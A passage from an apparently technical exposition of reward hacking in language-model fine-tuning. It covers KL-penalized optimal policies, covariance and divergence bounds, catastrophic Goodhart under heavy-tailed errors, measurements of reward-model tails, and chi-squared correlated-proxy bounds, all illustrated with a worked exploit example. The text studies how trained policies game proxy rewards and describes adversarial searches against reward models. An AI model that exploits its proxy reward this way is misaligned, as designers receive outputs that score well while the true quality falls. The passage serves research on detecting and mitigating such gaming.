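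where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for p(y) gives β log(π_λ(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting that into the penalized objective gives, for any policy π,

proxy return − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_λ).

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π_λ is the unique best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this derivation line by line, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches the same policy with a Lagrange multiplier. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory, and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

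At λ = 0, the policy is the reference. As λ rises, if one answer scores one point more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's becomes exp(λ) times what it was under the reference. The exact optimizer therefore follows a single curve through the set of policies. If the proxy misranks two policies that are not on this curve, the error does no harm.

### The covariance rule

To find out whether the true return rises or falls along the curve, let p̄ be the average proxy reward under the current policy. A small increase in λ changes log π_λ(y) at the rate p(y) − p̄, where p̄ comes from the change in log Z. The probability of y therefore changes at the rate π_λ(y) · (p(y) − p̄). Multiplying by the true reward and adding up over all answers gives

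d(true return)/dλ = Σ π_λ(y) · (p(y) − p̄) · t(y) = Cov(p, t).

The covariance is the average of p · t minus the product of the averages of p and t, all under the current policy. If it is positive under the reference policy, a small amount of optimization will raise the true return. The true return stops rising where the covariance reaches zero. Replacing t with p shows that the proxy return rises at a rate equal to the variance of p, which is never negative, so the proxy return never falls.

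In the three-answer example, the average of p · t under the reference is 0.499 × 1 × 1 − 0.001 × 5 × 10 = 0.449. The product of the averages is 0.504 × 0.489 = 0.246, so the covariance is about 0.20. Optimization therefore raises the true return at first, although the proxy is hackable in every neighborhood of the reference. The first small step gives the good answer about 55 times as much extra probability as the exploit. That step would lower the true return only if the exploit's true return were below −55. The covariance reaches zero at λ ≈ 0.37, when the exploit makes up about half a percent of answers.

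With the same rewards and the same reference, a different optimizer could lower the true return from the start. Karwowski and colleagues study steepest ascent, which moves the visit counts in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest per unit of straight-line distance. They show that if every action starts with nonzero probability, the true return rises at first when the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees. In the example, the angle is 164 degrees. Steepest ascent would take probability from both the plain answer and the good answer and give all of it to the exploit, because its direction doesn't depend on how rare the exploit is. The KL-penalized optimizer multiplies each probability by a factor, so a rare answer gains little at first.

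With many prompts, the true return changes at a rate equal to the average within-prompt covariance between the proxy and the true reward. Correlation across prompts does not affect this rate. A reward model that gives high scores to all answers on easy prompts may look accurate over a whole dataset even if its scores covary negatively with the true reward among the answers to each prompt.

Similar reasoning applies when a designer selects among a model's answers without training it further. Soft best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the reference policy and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ · score). Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues show in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) that the best λ is again the one at which the covariance of proxy and true reward is zero.

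To test this, they generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and built a proxy that matched the true reward except on the highest-scoring answers, where the true reward fell as the proxy rose. When they picked the top-scoring of n answers, the true reward rose with n and then fell. From about n = 50 onward, a well-chosen λ gave about 10 percent more true reward than picking the top scorer, even when the two rewards disagreed on only the top 5 percent of answers. Choosing λ, though, requires true scores for a sample of answers.

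The true return can have more than one turning point, so the point of zero covariance may not be the last. Khalaf and colleagues state that, for a class of methods that includes exponential reweighting, the true return has at most one turning point for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but this fails in an example with four answers. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and their true rewards are 0, 1, 0 and 1. Under the reference, the answers with proxy rewards 1, 2 and 3 are a hundredth, a millionth and a trillionth as likely as the answer with proxy reward 0. As λ rises, each answer in turn becomes the most likely, so the true return climbs above 0.8, drops below 0.2 and then climbs above 0.9. The true return has only one peak if the true reward rises and then falls as the proxy reward increases, as in the three-answer example.

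This matters for checks made only at the end of the path. A proxy can pass the two-policy test in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* and still lower the true return at the moderate values of λ that designers use.

### What a positive covariance leaves open

A positive covariance guarantees a gain for small enough λ, but it doesn't determine how small λ must be. Suppose the exploit had a probability of one in a million and a proxy reward of 100, with the rest of that 0.1 percent going to the good answer. The true return would then peak at λ ≈ 0.055 instead of 0.37, and by λ = 0.14 the exploit would make up more than half of all answers. Yet the initial covariance would look safer than before, because it would rise to about 0.25.

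Measuring how fast the covariance falls is of limited help in locating the peak. In the original example, the covariance starts at 0.20 and at first falls by 0.21 per unit of λ. A linear extrapolation puts the peak at λ ≈ 0.96, which is more than twice the correct value because the exploit's share grows exponentially.

The covariance is also hard to estimate when the worst answers are rare. If the exploit were worth −100, the covariance under the reference would be −0.20, and optimization would do harm from the start. But a sample of 100 answers would probably contain no exploit, and the estimate would then be about +0.25.

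The rule also assumes that training finds π_λ exactly, which real training does not do. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) notes the identity above, which means that a trained policy's shortfall in the penalized objective equals β times its KL divergence from π_λ. A run that nearly reaches the optimum must therefore end near π_λ.

In the example, however, a policy can score close to the optimum on the penalized objective and still have a lower true return than the reference. At λ = 0.37, the best policy has a true return of 0.536, compared with 0.489 for the reference. Another policy gives the exploit 1.24 percent of the time instead of 0.52 percent, and gives the plain answer correspondingly less often. On the penalized objective, it scores only 0.01 below the optimum and achieves about four fifths of the possible improvement over the reference. Its true return is 0.464, which is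 below the reference, but a designer who watched only the objective would think the run had succeeded.

### The case for ignoring the search path

Skalse and colleagues deliberately left the search path out of their definition. They call this choice conservative but reasonable, because researchers understand optimization in deep reinforcement learning poorly and its results are often random and far from optimal. They add that better optimization can change behavior abruptly. For example, a simulated running robot learned to cartwheel and did so much better than earlier policies that it broke the simulator. If a run can jump to any policy with a higher proxy return, we can't rely on its steps being small and smooth, and only a set of policies without misranked pairs would be safe.

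This is a strong objection to using the covariance rule as a guarantee. The rule describes an ideal optimizer, and the policy with 1.24 percent exploits shows that even a small departure from the ideal can eliminate the gain. The objection also stands despite the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, in which the true return rose and then fell in only a minority of cases. They computed their policies with value iteration, a planning method that comes very close to the exact optimum, so their results are weak evidence about noisy training. Skalse and colleagues cite training experiments by Pan and colleagues in which five of nine hand-built proxies led to hacking.

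But the objection does not affect the bound of 2ρ|u|, which covers every policy in the ball, including any that a run reaches by a sudden jump. A designer who enforces the limit on visit counts and knows the scale of the true reward can cap the loss without predicting the path training will take. However, a cap tight enough to be reassuring may also rule out most of the improvement training was meant to bring.

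If we assume nothing about the optimization path, we also can't choose between proxies. The reward model that scores the exploit at 5 and the one that scores it at −9 are both hackable, though the designer can lose 11 with one and at most 0.1 with the other. Nearly every possible proxy is hackable, so hackability is a poor reason to reject one. The covariance is a better basis for choosing because it is evidence about what training will probably do.

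Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. Validation tests the policy that training selected, so it doesn't require a theory of how training selected it. But it can still miss the exploit. Even if the exploit appears in 1.24 percent of answers, a reviewer who reads 100 answers has more than a one in four chance of never seeing it.

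## What a limit on KL divergence bounds, and what it leaves open

The bound of 2ρ|u| requires a limit on the straight-line distance between visit counts. Designers of language models usually limit KL divergence instead, because they can estimate it from sampled answers. A KL limit also caps how far the true return can move, but that cap depends on how extreme the rewards of rare answers are.

### Two bounds on expected reward

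Suppose all true rewards lie in an interval of length R. When the policy moves from π₀ to π, the true return changes by Σ (π(y) − π₀(y)) · t(y). Subtracting the interval's midpoint from every reward leaves this sum unchanged, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1, and afterwards no reward is further than R/2 from zero. The absolute differences in probability add up to twice the total variation distance, so the change is at most R times that distance. Pinsker's inequality then gives

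|J(π) − J(π₀)| ≤ R · √(KL/2).

A different bound covers rewards with no upper or lower limit. Let μ be the reference policy's return. A reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if, for every number s, the average of exp(s(t − μ)) under the reference is at most exp(s²σ²/2). A normal distribution satisfies this when σ is its standard deviation. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, shows that for such rewards

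|J(π) − J(π₀)| ≤ √(2σ² · KL).

This follows from the identity for the penalized objective, by which no policy can score more than β log Z. Setting β to 1 and using s(t − μ) as the reward gives

s · (J(π) − J(π₀)) − KL ≤ s²σ²/2.

Dividing by a positive s and choosing s = √(2KL)/σ gives the limit on gains, and negative values of s give the same limit on losses. By Hoeffding's lemma, any reward with range R is sub-Gaussian with σ = R/2, so the first bound is a special case of the second. For rewards with somewhat heavier, sub-gamma tails, Mroueh adds a term proportional to the KL divergence itself.

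Both bounds limit gains as much as losses. Mroueh emphasizes that, with sub-Gaussian rewards, no algorithm can exceed the square-root limit on gains, so doubling the possible improvement takes four times the divergence.

In the three-answer example, R is 11. For the range bound to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, a designer would have to cap the divergence at about 0.00017 nats. The best KL-penalized policy within that cap raises the true return by only 0.007, compared with 0.047 for the best one without the cap.

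The sub-Gaussian bound is tighter here because σ is about 2.8 rather than 5.5. With KL divergence limited to 0.1 nats, it allows a loss of up to 1.26, compared with 2.46 for the range bound. The worst policy within that limit loses 0.42.

The standard deviation of the true reward cannot be used as σ in the formula. It is 0.60 under the reference policy, which would give a limit of 0.27, and the worst policy exceeds that limit. Bounding the harm requires knowing the tail of the true reward's distribution under the reference policy, including the rewards of answers that designers have probably never seen.

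These formulas use the divergence over whole answers, averaged over prompts. An answer's divergence is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so 0.01 nats per token becomes 5 nats over 500 tokens. Because the limit applies to the average, a policy can diverge more on some prompts than on others. If every prompt were like the one in the example, always giving the exploit would give a divergence of log(1000) ≈ 6.9 nats per prompt. A limit of 0.1 nats on the average would therefore allow the policy to always give the exploit on about 1.4 percent of prompts and behave exactly like the reference on the rest.

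### The example along the KL-penalized path

The bounds cover the worst policy within the KL limit, but an exact optimizer follows the path π_λ. The divergence at each point on this path is λ times the proxy return, minus log Z.

| λ | KL divergence (nats) | Exploit's share | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.504 | 0.489 |
| 0.37 | 0.021 | 0.5% | 0.614 | 0.536 |
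| 0.615 | 0.071 | 1.5% | 0.714 | 0.489 |
| 1 | 0.351 | 7.4% | 1.047 | −0.064 |
| 1.5 | 2.208 | 39.8% | 2.481 | −3.486 |

A cap of 0.02 nats would be close to ideal, and any cap below 0.07 nats would leave the user better off than the reference policy does. At 0.35 nats, the true return is already below zero, which is worse than always giving the plain answer.

These thresholds are specific to this example. In the earlier variant, where the exploit has a reference probability of one in a million and a proxy reward of 100, the true return peaks at a divergence of about 0.0014 nats. A cap of 0.02 nats would be far too loose there, even though the exploit is a thousand times rarer than in this example. A designer can't find the right cap from the divergence alone, because the right cap depends on how highly the proxy scores answers that the reference policy almost never gives.

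### How much probability a rare answer can gain

Suppose the reference gives an answer with probability q. The cheapest way to raise it to p is to scale down all the other answers by the same factor, which costs

KL = p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

With q = 0.001 and a budget of 0.1 nats, p can reach about 0.037, which would make the exploit about 37 times as common as it was. However, the exact optimizer would raise p only to about 0.021 within the same budget.

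Making the answer much rarer under the reference policy helps little. With the same 0.1 nats, an answer that the reference gives once in a million times can reach 1.2 percent, and one that it gives once in a trillion times can reach 0.47 percent. Reducing the starting probability by a factor of a billion, from one in a thousand to one in a trillion, reduces the attainable probability only by a factor of eight.

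The reason is that q enters the cost only through its logarithm. The formula above is never less than p · log(1/q) − log 2, so a budget of k nats implies

p ≤ (k + log 2) / log(1/q).

Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that the attainable probability under a fixed KL budget is of order 1/log(1/q), whereas a cap on chi-squared divergence reduces it to order √q.

A policy can therefore stay within a KL cap and still give an answer that is extremely rare under the reference policy often enough to matter. If that answer has probability q under the reference policy and is worth L less than the usual one, the expected loss is roughly L times a small constant divided by log(1/q). This loss stays bounded if L grows no faster than log(1/q). If doubling log(1/q) can make an answer a thousand times as bad, the same small KL budget allows larger and larger losses as q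 shrinks.

### Heavy tails and arbitrarily high proxy returns

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out what happens when rewards grow faster than the logarithm of rarity. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if, for every s > 0,

exp(s · x) · Pr(reward > x) → ∞ as x → ∞.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Power laws and lognormal distributions are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

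Theorem 1 shows that if a reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, then for any target M and any positive limit ε, some distribution has an average reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference below ε. The proof raises the probabilities of all outcomes with rewards above a high threshold x, in proportion, until they total c/x. Each of those outcomes has a reward above x, so the average rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is at most about (c/x) · log(1/Pr(reward > x)), where Pr is the probability under the reference. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than x, so the divergence shrinks to zero as x rises.

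For example, suppose that under the reference policy a proxy reward exceeds x with probability 1/x², for x of 1 or more, so its average is 2. Answers with a reward above 1,000 then occur once in a million times. A policy that gives them once in a hundred times has an average proxy reward of about 22 and a divergence of 0.08 nats. Answers above a million occur once in a trillion times under the reference. A policy that gives them once in 100,000 times also has an average of about 22, but its divergence is only 0.00015 nats. With an exponential tail, where the chance of exceeding x is exp(−x), giving answers above either threshold at the same increased frequency as before adds about 10 to the average and produces a divergence of about 10 nats.

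By Theorem 2, if the reward has light tails, bounding the KL divergence also bounds the average reward, which approaches the reference policy's average as the divergence goes to zero. Mroueh's inequality gives an explicit bound for sub-Gaussian rewards.

Theorem 3 extends the first result to language models. The construction multiplies the probability of every complete answer with a reward above the threshold by one common factor, which raises it, and lowers the probability of all other answers by another common factor. The policy then samples each token from the conditional probabilities implied by this new distribution over answers. This works because generating text only appends tokens and the reward depends only on the finished answer. The policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is no larger than the divergence between their reward distributions, because answers with equal rewards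 keep their relative probabilities.

Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus an error, where the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward is light-tailed. Some policies then have an arbitrarily high proxy return and almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, but by Theorem 2 their true return is no higher in the limit than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

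"Catastrophic" here means that optimization achieves nothing, not that it causes a disaster. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing the measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The low-divergence policies of Theorem 3 are an example of the weak form if the true reward is light-tailed in both directions.

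However, the definition of heavy tails covers only high rewards. If the true reward has a heavy tail on the low side, because increasingly rare answers do increasingly great damage, we can apply Theorem 1 to the negative of the true reward. Some policies within any KL budget then have an arbitrarily low true return. A light-tailed proxy doesn't prevent this, though whether training would move towards those policies depends on how the proxy scores them. In replies to *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, the forum post that preceded the paper, one of its writers says that if the true reward and the error are both heavy-tailed, low divergence is compatible with almost any combination of true reward and error.

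### Light tails help only if the error is independent

Theorem 4 shows that the true return of the optimal KL-penalized policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that the true reward and the error are independent under the reference policy, both are light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit.

The covariance rule explains why. The optimizer multiplies each answer's probability by exp(λ · proxy), which splits into exp(λ · true reward) times exp(λ · error). Independence therefore survives along the whole path, and the covariance between the proxy and the true reward always equals the variance of the true reward. That variance can't be negative, so the true return never falls. The error wastes some of the divergence budget but does not turn optimization against the designer. (With exponential tails, the penalized objective has no maximum once λ is too large, so the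 argument applies only where an optimum exists.)

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think it doesn't hold in practice. It fails completely in the three-answer example, where the error is 0 for the two honest answers and 15 for the exploit, which has the lowest true reward. All the rewards in that example are bounded, so there are no heavy tails, but the true return still collapses.

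An error can also stop the true reward from growing even if it averages zero at every level of true reward. In another example from the paper, the true reward is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Very high proxy scores then nearly always come from cases where the true reward is between −1 and 1, so selecting for them keeps the average true reward in that range. The paper gives the limit of this average as 0, but it is actually 1, because a higher true reward within the range still makes a very high proxy score more likely. With either limit, the true reward doesn't grow without bound as it does in Theorem 4.

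Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the true reward and the error are independent. They model optimization as keeping only outcomes with a proxy score above a threshold m. If the true reward and the error are jointly normal and the true reward has the larger variance, the average true reward keeps growing in proportion to m, whatever the correlation between them. But the correlation between the proxy and the true reward among the remaining outcomes shrinks to zero, so a designer who monitored only that correlation would worry needlessly.

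The same holds along the KL-penalized path, because multiplying a joint normal distribution by exp(λ · proxy) shifts its averages but not its covariances. The true return then either keeps rising or falls from the start. A rise followed by a fall, as in the three-answer example, requires a more complicated relationship between error and true reward than a linear correlation.

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other case, the true reward is exponential with an average of 1, and the error has a power-law tail whose largest values tend to occur when the true reward is small. Raising the threshold drives the average true reward towards 0, its minimum. If the chance of an error above m is 1/m, the average is about 0.01 at m = 100. With a lighter tail, where the chance is 1/m², the average is about 0.0001. The lighter tail gives a worse result because an error of the same size requires a smaller true reward.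 The harm from optimization therefore depends on more than tail weight.

### Would training find these policies?

Theorem 3 proves only that policies with high proxy return and low divergence exist. When the proxy is unbounded and heavy-tailed, the penalized objective has no maximum, so the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy return and the divergence would both grow without limit, which might allow the true return to grow too.

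They are less optimistic about a hard cap on the divergence or a controller that keeps it at a target. Under either, a policy can raise its proxy return by exploiting the reward model more severely, giving up some of the quality of its ordinary answers to keep the divergence at the allowed level. When the proxy return is very large, the lost quality hardly reduces it. They support this with a toy model, not an experiment, so the effect is plausible but not established.

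Extreme answers are also hard to find by sampling. In the power-law example, training would have to draw about a trillion answers from the reference to see one with a reward above a million. It could find such answers sooner by generalizing from less extreme ones, but those would then appear in the training data too. One reader of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* objected that rewards so rare, yet large enough to change a policy, should be trivial to catch as outliers, unless a model works out the reward function and produces an extreme answer without having tried it in training. The writers accepted the criticism and changed their claim about detecting the exploitation from "could be impossible" to "could be difficult". Their remaining concern is future training methods that designers cannot inspect for such outliers.

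The simplest remedy is to bound the proxy. A bounded reward can't be heavy-tailed, so the range bound applies and a small divergence limits the proxy return. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports that a lower reward ceiling during PPO training had an effect similar to raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, which lowered the proxy reward and improved the policy's win rate.

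In the three-answer example, a ceiling of 1 on the proxy works very well because it gives the exploit and the good answer the same score. As λ rises, the true return then climbs steadily towards 0.978. With a ceiling of 2, the exploit would still have the highest score, and with enough optimization the policy would choose it almost every time. The ceiling has to be near the score of good answers, so setting it requires knowing that score.

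Bounding the proxy reward can also introduce an error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose true reward is profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and once a loss passes the clipping threshold, the agent receives no further penalty for making it larger. Clipping therefore does not bound the designer's losses, even though it limits what the agent can gain by exploiting the proxy.

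### Measurements of reward-model tails

Researchers cannot directly measure the tail of the true reward or of the error, so they measure the proxy's scores. A light-tailed proxy strongly suggests a light-tailed error, because a heavy tail in the error would have to cancel out a heavy tail in the true reward. A language model with a limited context can produce only finitely many answers, so its scores cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict mathematical sense. Researchers can still test whether a heavy-tailed distribution describes the scores well over the range they observe.

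Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens and 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens that the chat model Llama 7B-chat generated. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's text were both approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. Llama's text is the more relevant test because a designer would use a chat model, not random tokens, as the reference.

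Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for high-scoring token sequences with an optimization method developed to attack chatbots. The best sequence scored only 2.24, and Llama's log-probability for it was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1 percent of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. With the same divergence, a policy could always give answers from the top 1 in 630,000 of Llama's own, ranked by reward. Producing this sequence is therefore a very inefficient way to raise reward under a KL limit, though the search covered only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

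Later measurements mostly agree. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) analyzed the scores that a newer 8B reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series gave to a small model's work on competition mathematics. The full distributions were skewed and had several peaks, but the top 20 percent of scores fitted a normal tail in every case examined. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also describes common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

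Zhang and colleagues had to create heavy tails to study them, for instance by raising the size of each score to the eighth power while keeping its sign, which leaves the ranking of individual answers unchanged. As the policy moved away from the reference under a KL penalty, its score from a stronger reward model, used as a stand-in for the true reward, first rose and then collapsed. They also trained a policy to attack a Skywork reward model by feeding it tokens directly, without the prompt. Under a KL penalty, the attacked model's scores developed a heavier upper tail. Theorem 1 does not cover this result, because the heavier tail appears under the attacking policy rather than the reference. But the result shows that scores on ordinary answers may be a poor guide to scores on the answers that optimization reaches.

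A tail is hard to estimate even with many samples. One common method, the Hill estimator, uses only the largest values. *Best-of-Tails* explains that using very few of them makes the estimate noisy, while using more brings in values that are not part of the tail. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) gives the standard error of another method as about 1 divided by the square root of the number of extreme values when the tail is borderline light. The top 1 percent of 16,000 scores contains 160 values, so the standard error is about 0.08. A light tail with an index of 0 would then be hard to tell from a heavy tail with an index of 0.1.

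Whether bad answers have a heavier tail than good ones may matter more for over-optimization. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the spread of the scores suggests that incorrect answers may dominate among the highest scores. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves that if incorrect answers have the heavier tail, picking the highest-scoring of n answers leads to the worst outcome as n grows, even if correct answers usually score higher.

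This effect can occur under a KL penalty even when the scores of correct and incorrect answers are each normally distributed. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers are correct. Correct answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while incorrect answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. As the penalty is weakened, the share of correct answers rises from 50 percent to 60 percent at a divergence of 0.5 nats, returns to 50 percent at 2.1 nats, and then falls towards zero. Both distributions have light tails, so a test for heavy tails would not reveal the problem.

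## Limits on chi-squared divergence, probability ratios and visited states

A cap on KL divergence protects poorly against rare answers, because the divergence needed to make an answer common grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. Chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio itself, so it grows much faster with rarity. Using chi-squared divergence, a designer who knows how well the proxy correlates with the true reward under the reference policy can therefore sometimes show that a trained policy is no worse than the reference, without knowing how bad the worst answer is.

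### Proxies as correlated rewards

Laidlaw and colleagues call a reward function an r-correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The proxy is hackable if some policy that maximizes it has a lower true return than the reference policy.

The correlation requirement excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies. For example, maximizing the negative of the true reward also lowers the true return, but few people would call that hacking. The reference policy is the threshold, since a designer whose trained policy does worse would be better off deploying the reference. In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk about the paper, Laidlaw (2025) describes the reference as the behavior the designer had in mind when writing the reward, or the behavior that produced the data for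 learning it.

Outside that behavior, the correlation can fail completely. In the traffic simulator, a car trained to maximize average speed stopped on the on-ramp and stayed there, so highway traffic flowed freely but the cars queued behind it never reached the highway.

In the three-answer example, the standard deviations under the reference policy are 0.52 for the proxy and 0.60 for the true reward. Their covariance is 0.20, so the correlation r is about 0.65. The proxy is hackable because always giving the exploit maximizes the proxy but has a true return of −10. If the exploit had a true reward of −100, r would be negative and the reward model's score would not count as a proxy.

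### A lower bound on the change in true return

Laidlaw and colleagues scale visit counts so that they add up to 1, which turns returns into averages per step. Let G be the change in true return from the reference policy to a new policy, divided by the true reward's standard deviation under the reference. Let G̃ be the same quantity for the proxy, and let χ² be the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' scaled visit counts. Theorem 5.1 states that

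G ≥ (1/r) · [ G̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ].

The new policy must not visit any state-action pair that the reference never visits. Inside the brackets, G̃ is the apparent improvement, which the designer can measure. The other term is a deduction for moving away from the reference. It is zero when the correlation r is 1 and grows as r falls.

The proof is short. Subtract from each reward its average under the reference and divide by its standard deviation, giving z for the true reward and z̃ for the proxy. Under the reference, the combination z̃ − r·z has an average of zero and a variance of 1 − 2r² + r² = 1 − r². Its average under the new policy is G̃ − r·G, which we can also write as an average under the reference:

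G̃ − r·G = average of (ratio − 1) · (z̃ − r·z),

where "ratio" is the new policy's visits divided by the reference's. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the product of the two factors' root mean squares. These are √χ² and √(1 − r²), and rearranging gives the theorem.

A worse proxy does not give a better guarantee, despite the factor 1/r. G̃ can never exceed √χ², so the bound is at most (1 − √(1 − r²))/r times √χ². That multiplier rises with r. It is close to r/2 when r is small and about 0.37 at r = 0.65.

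Dropping the constants leaves an objective that a designer can train on:

proxy return − λ · √χ², with λ = √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider this guarantee weak. They look for the policy that does best under the least favorable true reward with the given correlation, and derive

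G ≥ r · G̃ − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G̃²).

This bound is never lower than the earlier one, but squaring both sides shows that both are positive exactly when G̃ exceeds √(1 − r²) · √χ². They therefore guarantee an improvement on the reference for the same policies, and differ only in how large that guaranteed improvement is.

### The example under a chi-squared limit

For a single prompt, we can work out which policy has the highest proxy return within a chi-squared divergence of D. By the same inequality, the best use of the budget is to make (ratio − 1) proportional to the proxy reward minus its average p̄:

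π(y) = π₀(y) · [ 1 + √D · (p(y) − p̄) / σ̃ ],

where σ̃ is the proxy's standard deviation. The true return then rises by √D times the covariance divided by σ̃, which equals r · σ · √D, where σ is the true reward's standard deviation. In the example this is 0.39 · √D.

| Chi-squared divergence | Plain | Good | Exploit | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.504 | 0.489 |
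| 0.1 | 34.7% | 65.0% | 0.37% | 0.668 | 0.612 |
| 1 | 1.5% | 97.5% | 0.97% | 1.024 | 0.879 |
| 1.06 | 0% | 99.0% | 0.99% | 1.040 | 0.891 |
| 3 | 0% | 95.3% | 4.7% | 1.187 | 0.487 |
| 10 | 0% | 90.3% | 9.7% | 1.387 | −0.065 |

At a divergence of 1, Theorem 5.1 guarantees a gain of 0.22, and the actual gain is 0.39. Liu and colleagues' bound gives 0.39 exactly.

The formula holds until the divergence reaches about 1.06, where the plain answer's probability reaches zero. Up to that point, the optimizer moves probability from the plain answer mostly to the good one, and the gain from more good answers exceeds the loss from more exploits. Beyond it, the exploit can gain probability only by taking it from the good answer, and each percentage point moved lowers the true return by 0.11. The true return falls back to the reference policy's level just before the divergence reaches 3.

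The KL-penalized optimizer never got the true return above 0.536, because it raises an answer's probability exponentially with the answer's score. Under a chi-squared limit, the ratio of the answer's probability to its probability under the reference policy rises only linearly with the score.

Making the exploit rarer delays harm under a chi-squared limit, whereas it led the KL-penalized optimizer to do harm sooner. In the earlier variant, where the exploit has a reference probability of one in a million and a proxy reward of 100, the true return under a chi-squared limit peaks at 0.998 and stays above the reference policy's until the divergence reaches about 2,070.

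With the correct correlation, the penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues recommend selects a policy that gives the exploit about 1.3 percent of the time and has a true return of 0.86. Liu and colleagues' objective selects the policy at the peak, with a true return of 0.891. Neither calculation uses the true reward of any individual answer.

### Estimating the correlation and the divergence

However, the guarantee depends on r, which is hard to estimate when the errors are rare. A sample of 100 answers from the reference policy will probably not include the exploit. If it doesn't, the proxy and the true reward agree on every sampled answer, so the estimate of r is 1 and the recommended λ is zero. Training with no penalty then leads to a policy that always gives the exploit.

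Underestimating r does little harm here. If the designer assumed r = 0.3, the penalized optimum would still have a true return of about 0.89. A designer who suspects rare errors should therefore assume a lower correlation than the sample estimate, though they can't determine from any sample how much lower it should be.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for a learned reward, r is at least 1 − ε if the mean squared error under the reference is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance. In the example, the mean squared error is 0.225 and the variance is 0.36, so r is at least 1 − 0.225/0.36 = 0.375. This limit has the same weakness, because all the error comes from the one answer in a thousand that a small test set would probably miss.

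The theorem does not guarantee that the bound can be made positive. For every r between 0 and 1, Lemma A.3 (called Theorem A.3 in the paper's main text) constructs a case in which some policy beats the reference on both rewards, but no policy has a positive bound. In the case for r = 0.5, the reference picks at random on two thirds of prompts between a right answer, worth 1 under both rewards, and a wrong answer, worth −1 under the true reward and 0 under the proxy. The remaining prompts have only one possible answer, worth 0 under the true reward and −1 under the proxy.

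Always giving the right answer raises the true return from 0 to 0.67 and the proxy return from 0 to 0.33. The theorem guarantees only that the true return does not fall by more than 0.49. Much of the proxy's variation lies between prompts. No policy can exploit or benefit from that variation, but it still lowers the correlation. With the recommended penalty, the best policy is the reference itself, so the designer avoids hacking but gets no improvement.

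Chi-squared divergence is also difficult to measure. It can grow quickly with the length of a text because average probability ratios multiply across tokens. If each of 500 tokens independently contributed a chi-squared divergence of 0.01, the divergence of the whole answer would be 1.01⁵⁰⁰ − 1, or about 144. A KL divergence of 0.01 nats per token would add up to only 5 nats. Estimates from samples also depend heavily on a few answers with very large ratios.

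To keep training stable, Laidlaw and colleagues capped the penalty on each step and dropped the most extreme 1 percent of values at each end when estimating the divergence. If a policy gives an answer 0.9 percent of the time and the reference gives it once in a million times, that answer contributes about 81 to the true divergence, but a trimmed estimate could leave it out. Trimming may be sensible for training, but a trimmed estimate is not enough to certify that a policy is safe.

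### How common a rare answer can become

Suppose the reference gives an answer with probability q. Under a chi-squared limit of D, a policy can raise this to at most

q + √(D · q · (1 − q)),

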